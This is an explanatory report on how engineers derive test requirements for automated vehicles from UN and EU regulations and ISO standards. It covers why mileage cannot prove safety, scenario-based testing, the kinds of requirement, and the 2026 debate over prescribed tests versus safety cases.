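# Deriving test requirements for automated vehicles from regulations and standards

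## Why mileage cannot prove safety, and what is tested instead

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking and signalling, and moment-to-moment choices such as when to change lane or how much room to leave a cyclist. The stated conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD), which consists of the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which its developers intend it to operate. For example, one ADS may drive only on motorways, in dry weather, at up to 130 km/h, while another may carry passengers through a city centre at night with nobody in the driver's seat.

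Governments have begun to write rules for automated vehicles, often in general terms. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body in which governments agree on common vehicle rules, approved the first global ones. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a manufacturer must demonstrate that its automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Someone still has to derive from those requirements what to measure, under which conditions, and which result counts as a pass, and the derivation has to convince an official who took no part in it.

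### Who does what in approval

In the European Union and Japan, among other places, a manufacturer needs type approval from a public body, the approval authority, before it may sell a new type of vehicle. The authority may designate another organisation, a technical service, to assess and test on its behalf. The manufacturer does most of the testing itself and assembles the results into a safety case, a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025), the manufacturer uses the safety case to decide whether the automated driving system (ADS) is ready for assessment, and the authority then uses it to decide whether the ADS meets the legal requirements and may go on the road.

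The authority can check the manufacturer's results by ordering confirmatory tests, which the assessor chooses to check particular claims in the safety case. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) has issued guidance on the tests that the authority conducts.

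The United States has no approval step of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards (self-certification). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. A manufacturer may therefore have to defend its choice of tests only after something has gone wrong, whereas in Europe it must do so before the first sale.

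To suit both systems, the World Forum approved two parallel texts. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty, whose members recognise one another's type approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members on 30 July that the Regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty, to which the United States belongs. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of that treaty then starts its own national process and may adopt all, part or none of the text.

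### The arithmetic of test driving

The most direct way to find out whether an ADS is safe would be to let it drive in real traffic and count the crashes. Carmakers already drive conventional models long distances before release. Mercedes-Benz, for example, covered 36 million test kilometres before it released one generation of its E-Class. These programmes can still leave many situations untested, because every conventional car has a licensed driver. If test drivers can control the car in a set of example situations, the manufacturer may assume that other drivers will be able to control it in others. An ADS has no such driver to fall back on, so its tests must also cover the competence that a human driver would provide.

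The difficulty is that fatal crashes are rare in relation to the distance people drive. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 32,719 deaths on their roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far an ADS would have to drive to demonstrate a rate that low. Their simplest case supposes a perfect test in which nobody dies. If the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, then the probability of getting through that mile safely is R = 1 − F, and the probability of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, the tester needs

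n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a death. For 95% confidence and the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million, n comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That is the lower bound, and it shows only that the ADS is probably no worse than people. Showing that it is better takes far more driving. Write H for the human rate and λ for the true rate of the ADS. Then

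n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where 1.645 is the statistical constant for 95% confidence and 0.842 the one for 80% power, meaning that the test has four chances in five of detecting an improvement that is real. For an ADS that causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the result is about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for the same hundred cars. The difference H − λ stands in the denominator, so the distance grows quickly as the ADS comes closer to human performance. At a 5% improvement it is 215 billion miles.

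Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for injuries and for crashes of all kinds, which are much more frequent. The distances below are in miles and are for 95% confidence. The times in brackets again assume a hundred cars driving nonstop.

| Event, with the human rate per 100 million miles | To show a rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | To measure such a rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% better, with 80% power |
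|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A large developer could drive some of the mileages required for injuries and crashes. Those miles would not establish the rate of fatal crashes, however, because an ADS may have a different mix of minor and severe crashes than human drivers. It might avoid most rear-end bumps but still, on rare occasions, fail at full speed in a way that no attentive person would.

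A similar calculation for a motorway system in Germany gives about 6.6 billion kilometres. Human drivers on German motorways cover an average of 662 million kilometres between fatal accidents. If an ADS is twice as good, it has to drive about ten times that distance to have a 50% chance of showing that it is better than human drivers, with a 5% risk of error. On average, five fatal accidents would occur during the test. Safer roads require longer tests, so 2.1 billion kilometres would be enough on German roads as a whole, where fatal accidents occur every 210 million kilometres.

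*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares three such estimates, from RAND, the supplier Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo, which range from 5 to 30 billion miles. It objects that all three rely on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is serious for Mobileye's estimate, which concerns an ADS 99.9% safer than people, because less than one death would be expected over 30 billion miles at that rate. It is less serious for RAND's 5 billion miles, over which about 43 deaths would be expected, and does not apply to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock derived without the bell curve. Better statistics may change the totals, but hardly by enough to make them achievable in a test programme.

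A fleet of ten thousand driverless cars could cover 11 billion miles in about five years, but putting that many on public roads would effectively be a product launch, and it would expose the public to the risk that the test was supposed to rule out. The miles also count only for the version of the system that drove them. If the manufacturer replaces a sensor or retrains the software that recognises pedestrians, the crash rate may rise or fall, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. The manufacturer could argue that the old miles still apply because the change was small, but it would then need a different kind of evidence to show that the effects were small too.

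Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and called for other methods, including simulation and scenario testing. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with these methods.

### Scenarios in place of kilometres

Most kilometres are uneventful, so driving another thousand on an empty motorway teaches testers very little. In scenario-based testing, testers therefore pick out the situations that matter and stage them instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time and distinguishes three levels of detail. One example of a scenario is a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead.

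A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary language: "On a motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the ADS vehicle's lane, a short distance ahead." Experts can discuss this description and check it against accident reports, but they cannot run it as a test.

A logical scenario turns the sentence into parameters with ranges. The ADS vehicle travels at 60 to 130 km/h. The other car is up to 40 km/h slower, crosses the lane marking 10 to 80 metres ahead, and moves sideways at 0.5 to 2 metres per second. Where recorded traffic data exist, testers can also assign a probability to each value to distinguish common cut-ins from very rare ones.

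A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. For example, the ADS vehicle travels at 110 km/h, the other car travels at 80 km/h, the gap is 25 metres and the sideways speed is 1 metre per second. If neither car changes speed, they touch after three seconds. A simulator or a test track can run this scenario.

Testing against a catalogue of scenarios introduces a new problem, because the catalogue contains only what somebody put into it, whereas a long drive on public roads samples whatever happens there, including things that nobody thought of. Neurohr and colleagues point out that experts cannot guarantee a complete catalogue, that recorded data help only if the relevant event left a trace in them, and that traffic changes after the catalogue is finished. Passing every scenario also does not yield a crash rate. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that, to calculate one, an analyst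 has to weight the crash probability and severity in each scenario by how often the scenario occurs on real roads.

### Where the evidence comes from

Because no single kind of test is sufficient, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the World Forum, developed a method that combines several parts, usually called pillars. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe five pillars, three of which are forms of testing.

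Simulation can run thousands of cut-ins overnight without endangering anyone, but its results are only as accurate as its models of the sensors, the vehicle and other people's driving. On a test track, engineers can repeat a few of the same cut-ins with a real vehicle and a soft dummy car, and compare the measured braking with the simulator's prediction. Public-road tests are the most realistic of the three because the ADS meets real drivers, but the tester cannot choose when a driver cuts in or how small the gap is, and cannot repeat the event.

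The remaining pillars cover what tests leave out. In an audit, the assessor examines the manufacturer's procedures, testing tools and safety management system, meaning the organisation and routines it uses to control safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life. In-service monitoring begins after release, when the manufacturer collects and reports data from vehicles in use. Mileage becomes useful again at this stage because a fleet in service drives farther than any test programme could and may encounter scenarios missing from the catalogue.

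The 2026 rules rely heavily on these two pillars. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer and the assessor therefore do much of the work of deciding what to test and what counts as a pass.

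### From a requirement to evidence

Five terms describe the steps of that work, and people often use them loosely. A clause in an older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how they differ. It requires that the system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

That clause is a safety requirement, which is a statement in a regulation or standard of what the vehicle or its manufacturer must achieve or do for safety. It applies to every road in the ODD and includes no measurement.

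A test requirement is derived from the safety requirement and specifies what the manufacturer must show by test, including the conditions, the quantity to observe and the criterion for a pass. For the cut-in it might read: "Within the ranges of the logical scenario, wherever a competent and careful human driver could have avoided a collision, the distance between the two vehicles must stay above zero." To write this requirement, someone has to decide which cut-ins are foreseeable and which are preventable. Op den Camp and de Gelder propose using traffic statistics to decide which are foreseeable. To decide which are preventable, they compare the ADS with a competent human driver, and they describe what such a driver could prevent as a research topic in its own right.

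A test case is one executable test with every parameter fixed and an expected result. For example, a cut-in at 110 km/h with a gap of 25 metres becomes a test case once the tester adds the expected result, "no contact".

The acceptance criterion is the threshold or rule for judging whether a result, or a set of results, is sufficient. If the ADS vehicle brakes late and ends up half a metre behind the other car, it passes if the criterion is "no contact" but fails if the criterion is a distance of at least two metres. A set of results needs its own rule, such as that every preventable cut-in must end without contact.

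Evidence is a test result plus the information an assessor needs to rely on it. An assessor can conclude little from a "pass" in a spreadsheet without knowing which software version ran, whether anyone had compared the simulator with a real vehicle, how the manufacturer chose the test cases, and how much of the ODD they cover.

Breaking safety requirements down in this way, called decomposition, is meant to produce evidence that an authority can believe while keeping the number of tests feasible. These aims can conflict. Ten values for each of the four cut-in parameters make 10,000 concrete scenarios, while five values each make only 625. But the coarser grid leaves wider gaps between tested values, and Neurohr and colleagues warn that a safety violation may go undiscovered in such a gap. Testers usually assume that the gaps contain no violations, reasoning that a slightly different cut-in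 will produce a slightly different response. This assumption is mostly reasonable for brakes and tyres, but much weaker for perception software built with machine learning, which can misread an image after a minor change to it.

More runs do not automatically make the evidence stronger. A very fine grid produces many redundant test cases, and a million runs in a simulator that nobody has checked against a real car may be less convincing than fifty on a track. A manufacturer that leaves tests out must explain why they would not have changed the verdict, in a way the authority can check.

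## What regulators and standards require, and how much testing they prescribe

Some clauses that manufacturers must break down include a formula and a table of values. Others set a goal that nobody can measure directly, or concern the manufacturer's organisation rather than the vehicle. The regulations differ in how many tests they prescribe, and the newest ones leave most of that choice to the manufacturer and the assessor.

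### Four kinds of requirement

Op den Camp and de Gelder divide requirements for vehicle behaviour into specific, general and soft ones, and take an example of each from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the limit has been 130 km/h since January 2023.

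A specific requirement names a quantity and usually the value it must reach. Clause 5.2.3.3 sets the smallest distance that the system may leave to the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 60 km/h:

d = v × t

where v is the speed of the ADS vehicle in metres per second and t is a time gap that grows with speed. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives a passenger car 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h, which makes 20.8 metres, and 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, which makes 26.7 metres. Buses and heavier lorries must leave 40 metres at 60 km/h. Between the rows of the table the tester interpolates, so a car at 45 km/h needs 1.45 seconds, or 18.1 metres. Anyone who has measured the speed and the distance can decide whether the car passed.

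Even this clause is only partly specific. The table stops at 60 km/h, and above that speed the system must keep the distance prescribed by the country's traffic law. If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the system must restore it at the next opportunity "without any harsh braking", but the clause gives no figure for how soon this must happen or how much braking counts as harsh.

A general requirement sets a goal without saying how to measure it. The example is clause 5.1.1, the rule against reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. For a few situations the regulation itself turns this goal into numbers. One is the cut-in, where the measure is the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid a collision if

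TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is now the closing speed in metres per second. A vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to lose the difference in speed, and dividing that distance by v gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds leave time for the system to react and the brakes to build up force.

In the earlier example, a car at 80 km/h moves in front of an ADS vehicle at 110 km/h. The closing speed is 8.3 metres per second and the threshold is 1.04 seconds. With a gap of 25 metres, the time to collision is three seconds, so the system has to avoid the collision. With a gap of 8 metres, it is 0.96 seconds, so the system only has to reduce the risk as far as it can. The formula assumes the other car keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The regulation has no such formula for a load that falls off a lorry, so the manufacturer has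 to argue what was preventable in that case.

Soft requirements tell the manufacturer what to aim for. Under clause 5.2.1, the system "shall aim" to keep the vehicle in a stable motion inside its lane to avoid confusing other road users. Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that the regulation gives no strict metric for this and leaves the method of evaluation open. Some soft requirements do include a number, such as the requirement that the system aim to keep the additional sideways acceleration below 1 m/s² during a lane change. A tester can measure that acceleration precisely, but the regulation doesn't specify how many exceedances are too many.

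A fourth kind of clause covers the manufacturer's own processes, which no test of a car could check. The manufacturer must have a safety management system with working processes for design, testing, failure tracking and remedy. It must also make sure that its suppliers have such a system, and show that independent internal auditors check the processes periodically. An assessor turns such a clause into questions instead of test requirements, such as who decides that a failed test calls for a redesign, and where the last such decision is recorded. These clauses still matter for testing, because a manufacturer that keeps such records can provide traceability, meaning recorded links in both directions between each requirement and its tests and results.

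| Kind of requirement | Example from Regulation No. 157 | What the text supplies | Evidence the manufacturer provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Minimum following distance | Quantity and threshold | Every test with its result, and how well the tests cover the ODD |
| General | No foreseeable and preventable collisions | A goal | An argument, backed by figures, about which collisions count and how the system avoids them |
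| Soft | Stable motion in the lane | A direction | A description of the system's responses, with test reports that the authority can spot-check |
| Process | Safety management system | Duties of the organisation | Procedures and records for an audit |

### UN Regulation No. 157 and its annexed tests

Regulation No. 157 prescribes track and public-road tests, which the technical service must carry out or witness. On the track, the vehicle must keep its lane behind a swerving car and with another vehicle close beside it, for at least five minutes if the system is limited to 60 km/h. It must stop for a stationary car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian and a blocked lane, including on a curve, and for a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h. It must also follow a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more, and cope with vehicles that cut in.

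The annex prescribes these situations but mostly leaves the values open. The approval authority chooses the speeds, lane curvature and target position, and records them so that others can repeat the test. Where a critical traffic scenario allows it, the authority must include cases from a "difficult" range, in which gentle braking would not prevent a collision, and cases in which no system could avoid one. The unavoidable cases are used to check whether the system keeps responding even when it cannot prevent the collision. The manufacturer may demonstrate this with documents if the authority agrees.

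According to the annex, the pass and fail criteria come solely from the technical requirements, which are supposed to be worded so that they determine a pass or fail for any combination of parameters in which the system is designed to work. The requirement on following distance does this, so a test at 45 km/h has as clear an outcome as one at 50 km/h. The requirement for stable motion in the lane hardly does, because the assessor watches the car for five minutes and has to judge whether its motion is stable.

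The annex's list is a minimum that applies until the parties agree on more specific test provisions. For all other conditions in the ODD, the manufacturer must convince the authority during the audit that the vehicle remains under safe control. The authority also checks how the system reacts to a fault in at least one component, but may not test several simultaneous faults. Simulation can support the case but cannot replace the physical tests. So even under this regulation, the manufacturer provides most of the evidence for most of the ODD. The parties continue to revise the text, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a fourth supplement to the 2023 version as adopted.

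### The EU rules for fully automated vehicles

The EU regulation of 2022 applies to vehicles that can operate without a driver in at least one mode. It covers passenger and goods transport within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and automated valet parking. City streets are much more varied than motorways, so the list of requirements and tests is longer.

The European Commission prescribes a minimum set of traffic scenarios and their parameters, which apply wherever the scenarios are relevant to the ODD. The scenarios include lane changes, turning across oncoming traffic, cut-ins, crossing pedestrians and cyclists, motorway entries and exits, and toll stations. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the ADS must reduce the vehicle's speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

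For cut-ins, the EU uses the same physics as Regulation No. 157 but different assumptions. It allows 0.1 seconds for the ADS to start braking and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force, a delay equivalent to losing about 0.25 seconds of full braking. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the ADS must therefore avoid a collision if the other vehicle cuts in at least 0.94 seconds, or about 8 metres, ahead. If the vehicle carries standing passengers, the regulation assumes braking at only 2.4 m/s², because harder braking could make them fall, and the threshold rises to 1.9 seconds, or 16 metres. At that closing speed, a car must avoid a collision after a cut-in at 12 metres, but a shuttle bus with standing passengers need not.

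These thresholds apply whatever the environmental conditions. On ice, however, tyres cannot come close to 6 m/s², so a manufacturer would have to exclude icy roads from the ODD or explain why it uses other values. The thresholds are defaults, and the regulation permits deviations if the manufacturer documents its assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

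The manufacturer must also generate scenarios that are not on the list, and the regulation outlines a procedure for doing so. The manufacturer lists the objects and events that the ODD contains and pairs each with a suitable response, such as yielding, decelerating, stopping or following when a car cuts in. This gives nominal scenarios, in which nothing critical happens. Critical scenarios come from extreme values of the nominal ones or from a systematic search for weaknesses, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Failure scenarios come from an analysis of what can break. The manufacturer must support its choice of parameters with evidence, for instance from accident records, and should not limit itself to values already observed.

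The approval tests fall into thirteen groups, and the authority must conduct or witness those that belong to the ODD. The obstacle group has fourteen variants. In one, the vehicle turns right across the path of a cyclist travelling at 15 km/h, and another uses objects such as a fallen scooter or a dustbin. A separate group tests that the vehicle does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole lid or a small branch, because a vehicle that brakes hard for everything would pass the obstacle tests but endanger the traffic behind it.

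As in Regulation No. 157, the authority varies the test parameters and the manufacturer is responsible for untested conditions. The EU also requires a separate certificate for the safety management system, valid for at most three years. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle may also lose its approval.

### What changed in March 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules with effect from 24 March. Since 2022, the EU had limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. The Commission decided to lift this limit for valet parking first, and added an annex with technical requirements and tests for it. The Commission also widened the definition of valet parking, which no longer mentions predefined parking facilities or requires a vehicle that a person can also drive.

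Other changes brought several definitions closer to the UN texts. The tightened clause on suppliers now requires the manufacturer's safety management arrangements to cover every organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the ADS, including service providers. The minimum scenarios for other vehicles did not change, apart from a redrawn figure.

The parking annex comes closest of these texts to a script. It contains seven groups of scenarios, most with a starting condition and numbered steps. In one test, the tester places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and within a metre of where a ramp levels out. The car must stop, then continue once the tester removes the object. In other tests, the tester covers a sensor, interrupts the wireless link to the car park or puts down objects that sensors detect poorly.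 A detailed script is feasible because the ODD is narrow, with a top speed of 30 km/h and a limited range of possible events.

It still leaves important choices to the manufacturer and the authority. The manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object, which the annex defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A manufacturer that declares a larger object faces an easier test, unless the authority objects. The authority also sets the pass and fail criteria, based on the requirements.

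One of those requirements is stricter than its counterpart for road traffic. While parking, the ADS must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path in the direction of driving, with no exception for short warning times. Under the EU's braking assumptions for cars, a vehicle at 30 km/h needs about 8 metres to stop, and one at 10 km/h needs 1.3 metres. The manufacturer chooses the maximum speed within the limit, so in practice the clause makes the manufacturer choose a low speed for a car park full of pillars.

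### The UN texts of June 2026

The UN Regulation that the World Forum approved on 24 June is No. 185. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that late changes filled the blanks in the draft with this number, and the United Nations notice of 30 July also uses it, still in square brackets. Because members have six months to object, the regulation can enter into force on 30 January 2027 at the earliest, not in roughly a month, as UN News reported in June.

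The parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR) has no common date of this kind. As NHTSA explained in January, a favourable vote establishes the GTR, but it then has to pass through each country's own process. A party that concludes it cannot adopt the text has to tell the World Forum why. The GTR places no obligations on manufacturers in a country until that country has finished this process.

Both texts apply to automated driving in general, and No. 185 covers everything from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries. A list of track tests that suited a motorway lorry would miss most of what a robotaxi does, which helps to explain why the drafters did not prescribe one. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the GTR requires the manufacturer to operate a safety management system, validate the ADS in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic, document a safety case, and monitor and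 report on the vehicles after their release. An annex on behavioural competencies and scenarios helps the manufacturer derive the tests.

This is the background to the earlier remark by Japan's representative that strict test methods and pass/fail criteria play the smaller part in the drafts. The requirements on driving are mostly general. The draft GTR that NHTSA published for comment required that the ADS "shall not cause collisions". Regulation No. 157 limits the same duty to collisions that are foreseeable and preventable, whereas the draft GTR limits it to collisions that the ADS causes. An ADS vehicle that another driver hits from behind at a red light has presumably not caused the collision, but in less obvious cases a tester needs a rule for deciding. The draft acknowledged in a footnote that analysing causes is complicated.

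Definitions can change the amount of testing just as much. In May 2026 the working party that prepared the texts discussed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users". The drafts already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but the definition determines who the general duties apply to. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until after the vote.

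A guidance and interpretation document may add detail. The representative of the Netherlands reported progress on it at the March session of the World Forum, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What the standards add

Engineers already have a good deal of guidance on turning general requirements into tests. Most of it comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose documents describe methods that experts have agreed on.

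ISO 34502 sets out a scenario-based process for evaluating the safety of an ADS on motorways and similar roads. The developer looks systematically for scenarios in which something disturbs the system's perception, the surrounding traffic creates a danger, or the vehicle becomes hard to control. The developer then tests whether the ADS avoids the collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

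ISO 34505 covers how to turn scenarios into test cases. Under the standard, testers evaluate which scenarios are worth testing for a given purpose and add what a test needs, such as starting conditions and an expected result.

ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole development of an ADS, from safety principles through design to verification and validation. It calls for the developer to combine the results in a safety case that also covers faults, cybersecurity and the role of the user. As a technical specification, it has a lower status than a full international standard.

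ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for instance when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. It requires developers to find the conditions that trigger such behaviour, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and search for hazardous scenarios not yet identified. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and it lists in detail the topics the safety case has to address. It does not prescribe particular road tests or a threshold for being safe enough, so the developer has to justify both.

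A developer conforms to a standard by following its provisions, which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Compliance with the law is compulsory, and the approval authority or a court decides whether a manufacturer has complied. An ADS may conform to all five standards and still be refused approval, for example because it breaks a national traffic rule. A manufacturer can also obtain approval using methods that no standard describes, if the authority accepts them.

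Laws sometimes make parts of a standard binding by referring to them. Regulation No. 157 specifies soft dummy targets that follow the ISO 19206 series. Both that regulation and the EU rules require assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448. ISO 21448 replaced ISO/PAS 21448 in 2022, but the EU's 2026 amendments did not update the reference.

Authorities can also connect regulations and standards by publishing what Op den Camp and de Gelder call acceptable means of compliance, which are procedures an authority recognises in advance as a way to meet a requirement. A manufacturer may choose another way but must then demonstrate that it is equivalent, and the authority judges each case separately. This would give a standard practical weight without making it law. Regulators could also revise the procedure as methods improve without changing the regulation.

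In China, a mandatory national standard is legally binding. China is preparing one for ADS, and its representative told the UN working party in January that the standard builds on the draft GTR with additional and more detailed provisions. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the industry ministry plans more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need nobody to do so within their ODD. It also plans stronger requirements on user training and information to prevent misuse. The ministry's announcement gave no thresholds or numbers of tests, but it shows that China, one of the GTR's main drafters, considers the common text too general to regulate with on its own.

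### The dispute over prescribed tests

Fixed tests have the advantage of producing comparable results. If two cars face the same dummy at the same speed, anyone can see which one stopped, and officials can repeat the test to check the result. Manufacturers also know in advance what they have to achieve. American law depends heavily on this, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, which works only if the standards are objective enough for them to determine whether they comply.

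One objection to a fixed list of tests is that developers can train for it. An ADS tuned to a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h may do less well with a child who runs, hesitates and turns back. The UN and EU rules reduce this problem by letting the authority choose the parameters and add tests. The other objection, which is harder to meet, is that a fixed list, like any catalogue of scenarios, may omit situations in a particular vehicle's ODD. For example, an automated lorry in a container port needs to recognise straddle carriers, which a general list is unlikely to include.

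A safety case can deal with the straddle carriers because the manufacturer builds it around the system and its ODD. However, somebody has to judge whether the argument is good enough, and two competent assessors may disagree. Such disagreement matters more under Regulation No. 185 because, with mutual recognition, a lenient authority could open the market in many countries. In January, Switzerland asked the UN working party whether the requirements on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

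In the United States, NHTSA invited comments on the draft GTR in January 2026. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, responded in February. It supported safety cases but wanted NHTSA or independent experts to check them, warning that they could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also argued that comparison with a competent and careful human driver is insufficient without objective criteria, and that a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from meeting enforceable standards.

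In a survey of 2,130 American adults cited by Consumer Reports, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. The test would check whether a vehicle detects and responds to people and objects as well as a human driver does. The survey shows that the public finds a fixed test reassuring, but a survey cannot establish whether vehicles that pass such a test crash less often.

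The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, supported approval of the GTR but found it too vague about results and too prescriptive about manufacturers' internal processes. It objected that the draft does not define the competent human driver or specify how many scenarios are sufficient, and so creates an "infinite test space". It also objected that the requirements for internal processes extend to the qualifications of individual employees who run simulations.

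Both organisations want measurable criteria for how an ADS drives, and neither thinks the draft provides them. They disagree about who should check the manufacturer's claims, and when. The Alliance opposed any review before vehicles go on sale, which it described as type approval under another name. It preferred that NHTSA audit documents and concentrate on vehicles already in use. It wanted manufacturers to be free to use their own staff as independent reviewers, as long as those staff are organisationally separate from the developers. It also suggested that an audit of the manufacturer's testing could replace confirmatory tests.

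In support, the Alliance claimed that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as thoroughly as the GTR envisages. If that is true, it is a reason not to make approval depend on such assessments. It is equally a reason to prescribe some tests, because an authority that lacks the expertise to assess a safety case thoroughly can still test how a car responds to a dummy in its path. The EU and Regulation No. 157 take roughly this approach, requiring a minimum set of witnessed tests and a documented argument for the rest. The tests cannot establish that the ADS is safe across its ODD, but they give the authority a few results that did not come from the manufacturer.

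The Alliance also raised a problem specific to American courts, where lawyers can obtain a company's internal documents. It wanted to prevent safety analyses from being used as admissions of fault, especially if the law contains absolute duties such as never causing a collision. The concern is partly self-interested, but the problem could also affect the quality of the evidence, because an engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read the safety case has reason to leave out doubts that an assessor would need to know about.

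NHTSA has acknowledged that the data and methods for ADS performance standards are still missing. Until better metrics exist, the Alliance would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk as the general standard, which it calls more workable than the comparison with a human driver. But unreasonable risk is no easier to measure. Consumer Reports notes that NHTSA mostly determines whether a risk is unreasonable through its powers over defects and non-compliance, after the vehicles are on the road.

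## Turning a clause into a test requirement

A clause applies to every manufacturer, so its drafters cannot name the speeds, sensors or roads of a particular vehicle. The engineer who derives a test requirement from the clause chooses those details. An assessor who disagrees with one of these choices may reject every result that depends on it.

### The six steps

The engineer isolates each obligation in the clause and states when it applies. The engineer then names the quantity to observe, sets the criterion it must meet, chooses scenarios that test the obligation, and records which clause the requirement came from.

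Clause 5.1.1.1 of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers what an automated lane keeping system must do after a collision, shows why it helps to separate these steps. The system must respond to any collision that calls for a response under national traffic rules and that a competent and careful human driver could be expected to notice. It must also ask the driver to take over, unless it is already doing so.

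A clause that requires a vehicle to stop after a collision and alert its driver contains two obligations. If the engineer wrote a single test requirement, such as "responds correctly to a collision", the tester would not know whether to pass or fail a vehicle that stops but never alerts its driver. Words such as "and", "unless" and "including" often signal a further obligation or an exception.

The trigger is the event or condition that brings an obligation into force. The trigger for responding to a collision is that a collision has occurred and a careful driver could have noticed it. For example, traffic law may require a driver to stop after scraping a parked car's mirror, but the obligation does not apply if the contact was too slight for a careful driver to notice.

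The ODD adds further conditions. Regulation No. 157 distinguishes the top speed the manufacturer declares for the best conditions, the top speed the system allows in the current weather, and the speed the vehicle is travelling. A tester who plans a cut-in at 110 km/h in heavy rain may find that the system will not exceed 80 km/h. The run then provides information about the ODD, but not about how the system would have handled the planned cut-in. The engineer also has to specify the state of the system, because another car can cut in after the system has asked the driver to take over. The system keeps driving until the driver responds or it begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk.

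The quantity should be one that an instrument outside the ADS can record, such as the vehicle's speed or the time when the driver warning appears. The criterion gives that quantity a threshold, a time limit and a tolerance. The regulation mentions coming to a standstill as one possible response to a collision, but clause 5.1.1.1 sets no deadline for it, so the engineer has to propose and justify one.

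A test scenario must exercise the obligation, and testers must be able to run it. Running it can be difficult when the vehicle chooses its own speed. In 2023, France presented a report to the World Forum on how well existing UN vehicle regulations suit automated vehicles. According to UNECE, the report recommended a special test mode for performance tests. Without such a mode, testers have to influence the vehicle indirectly, for instance by driving a slower car in front of it.

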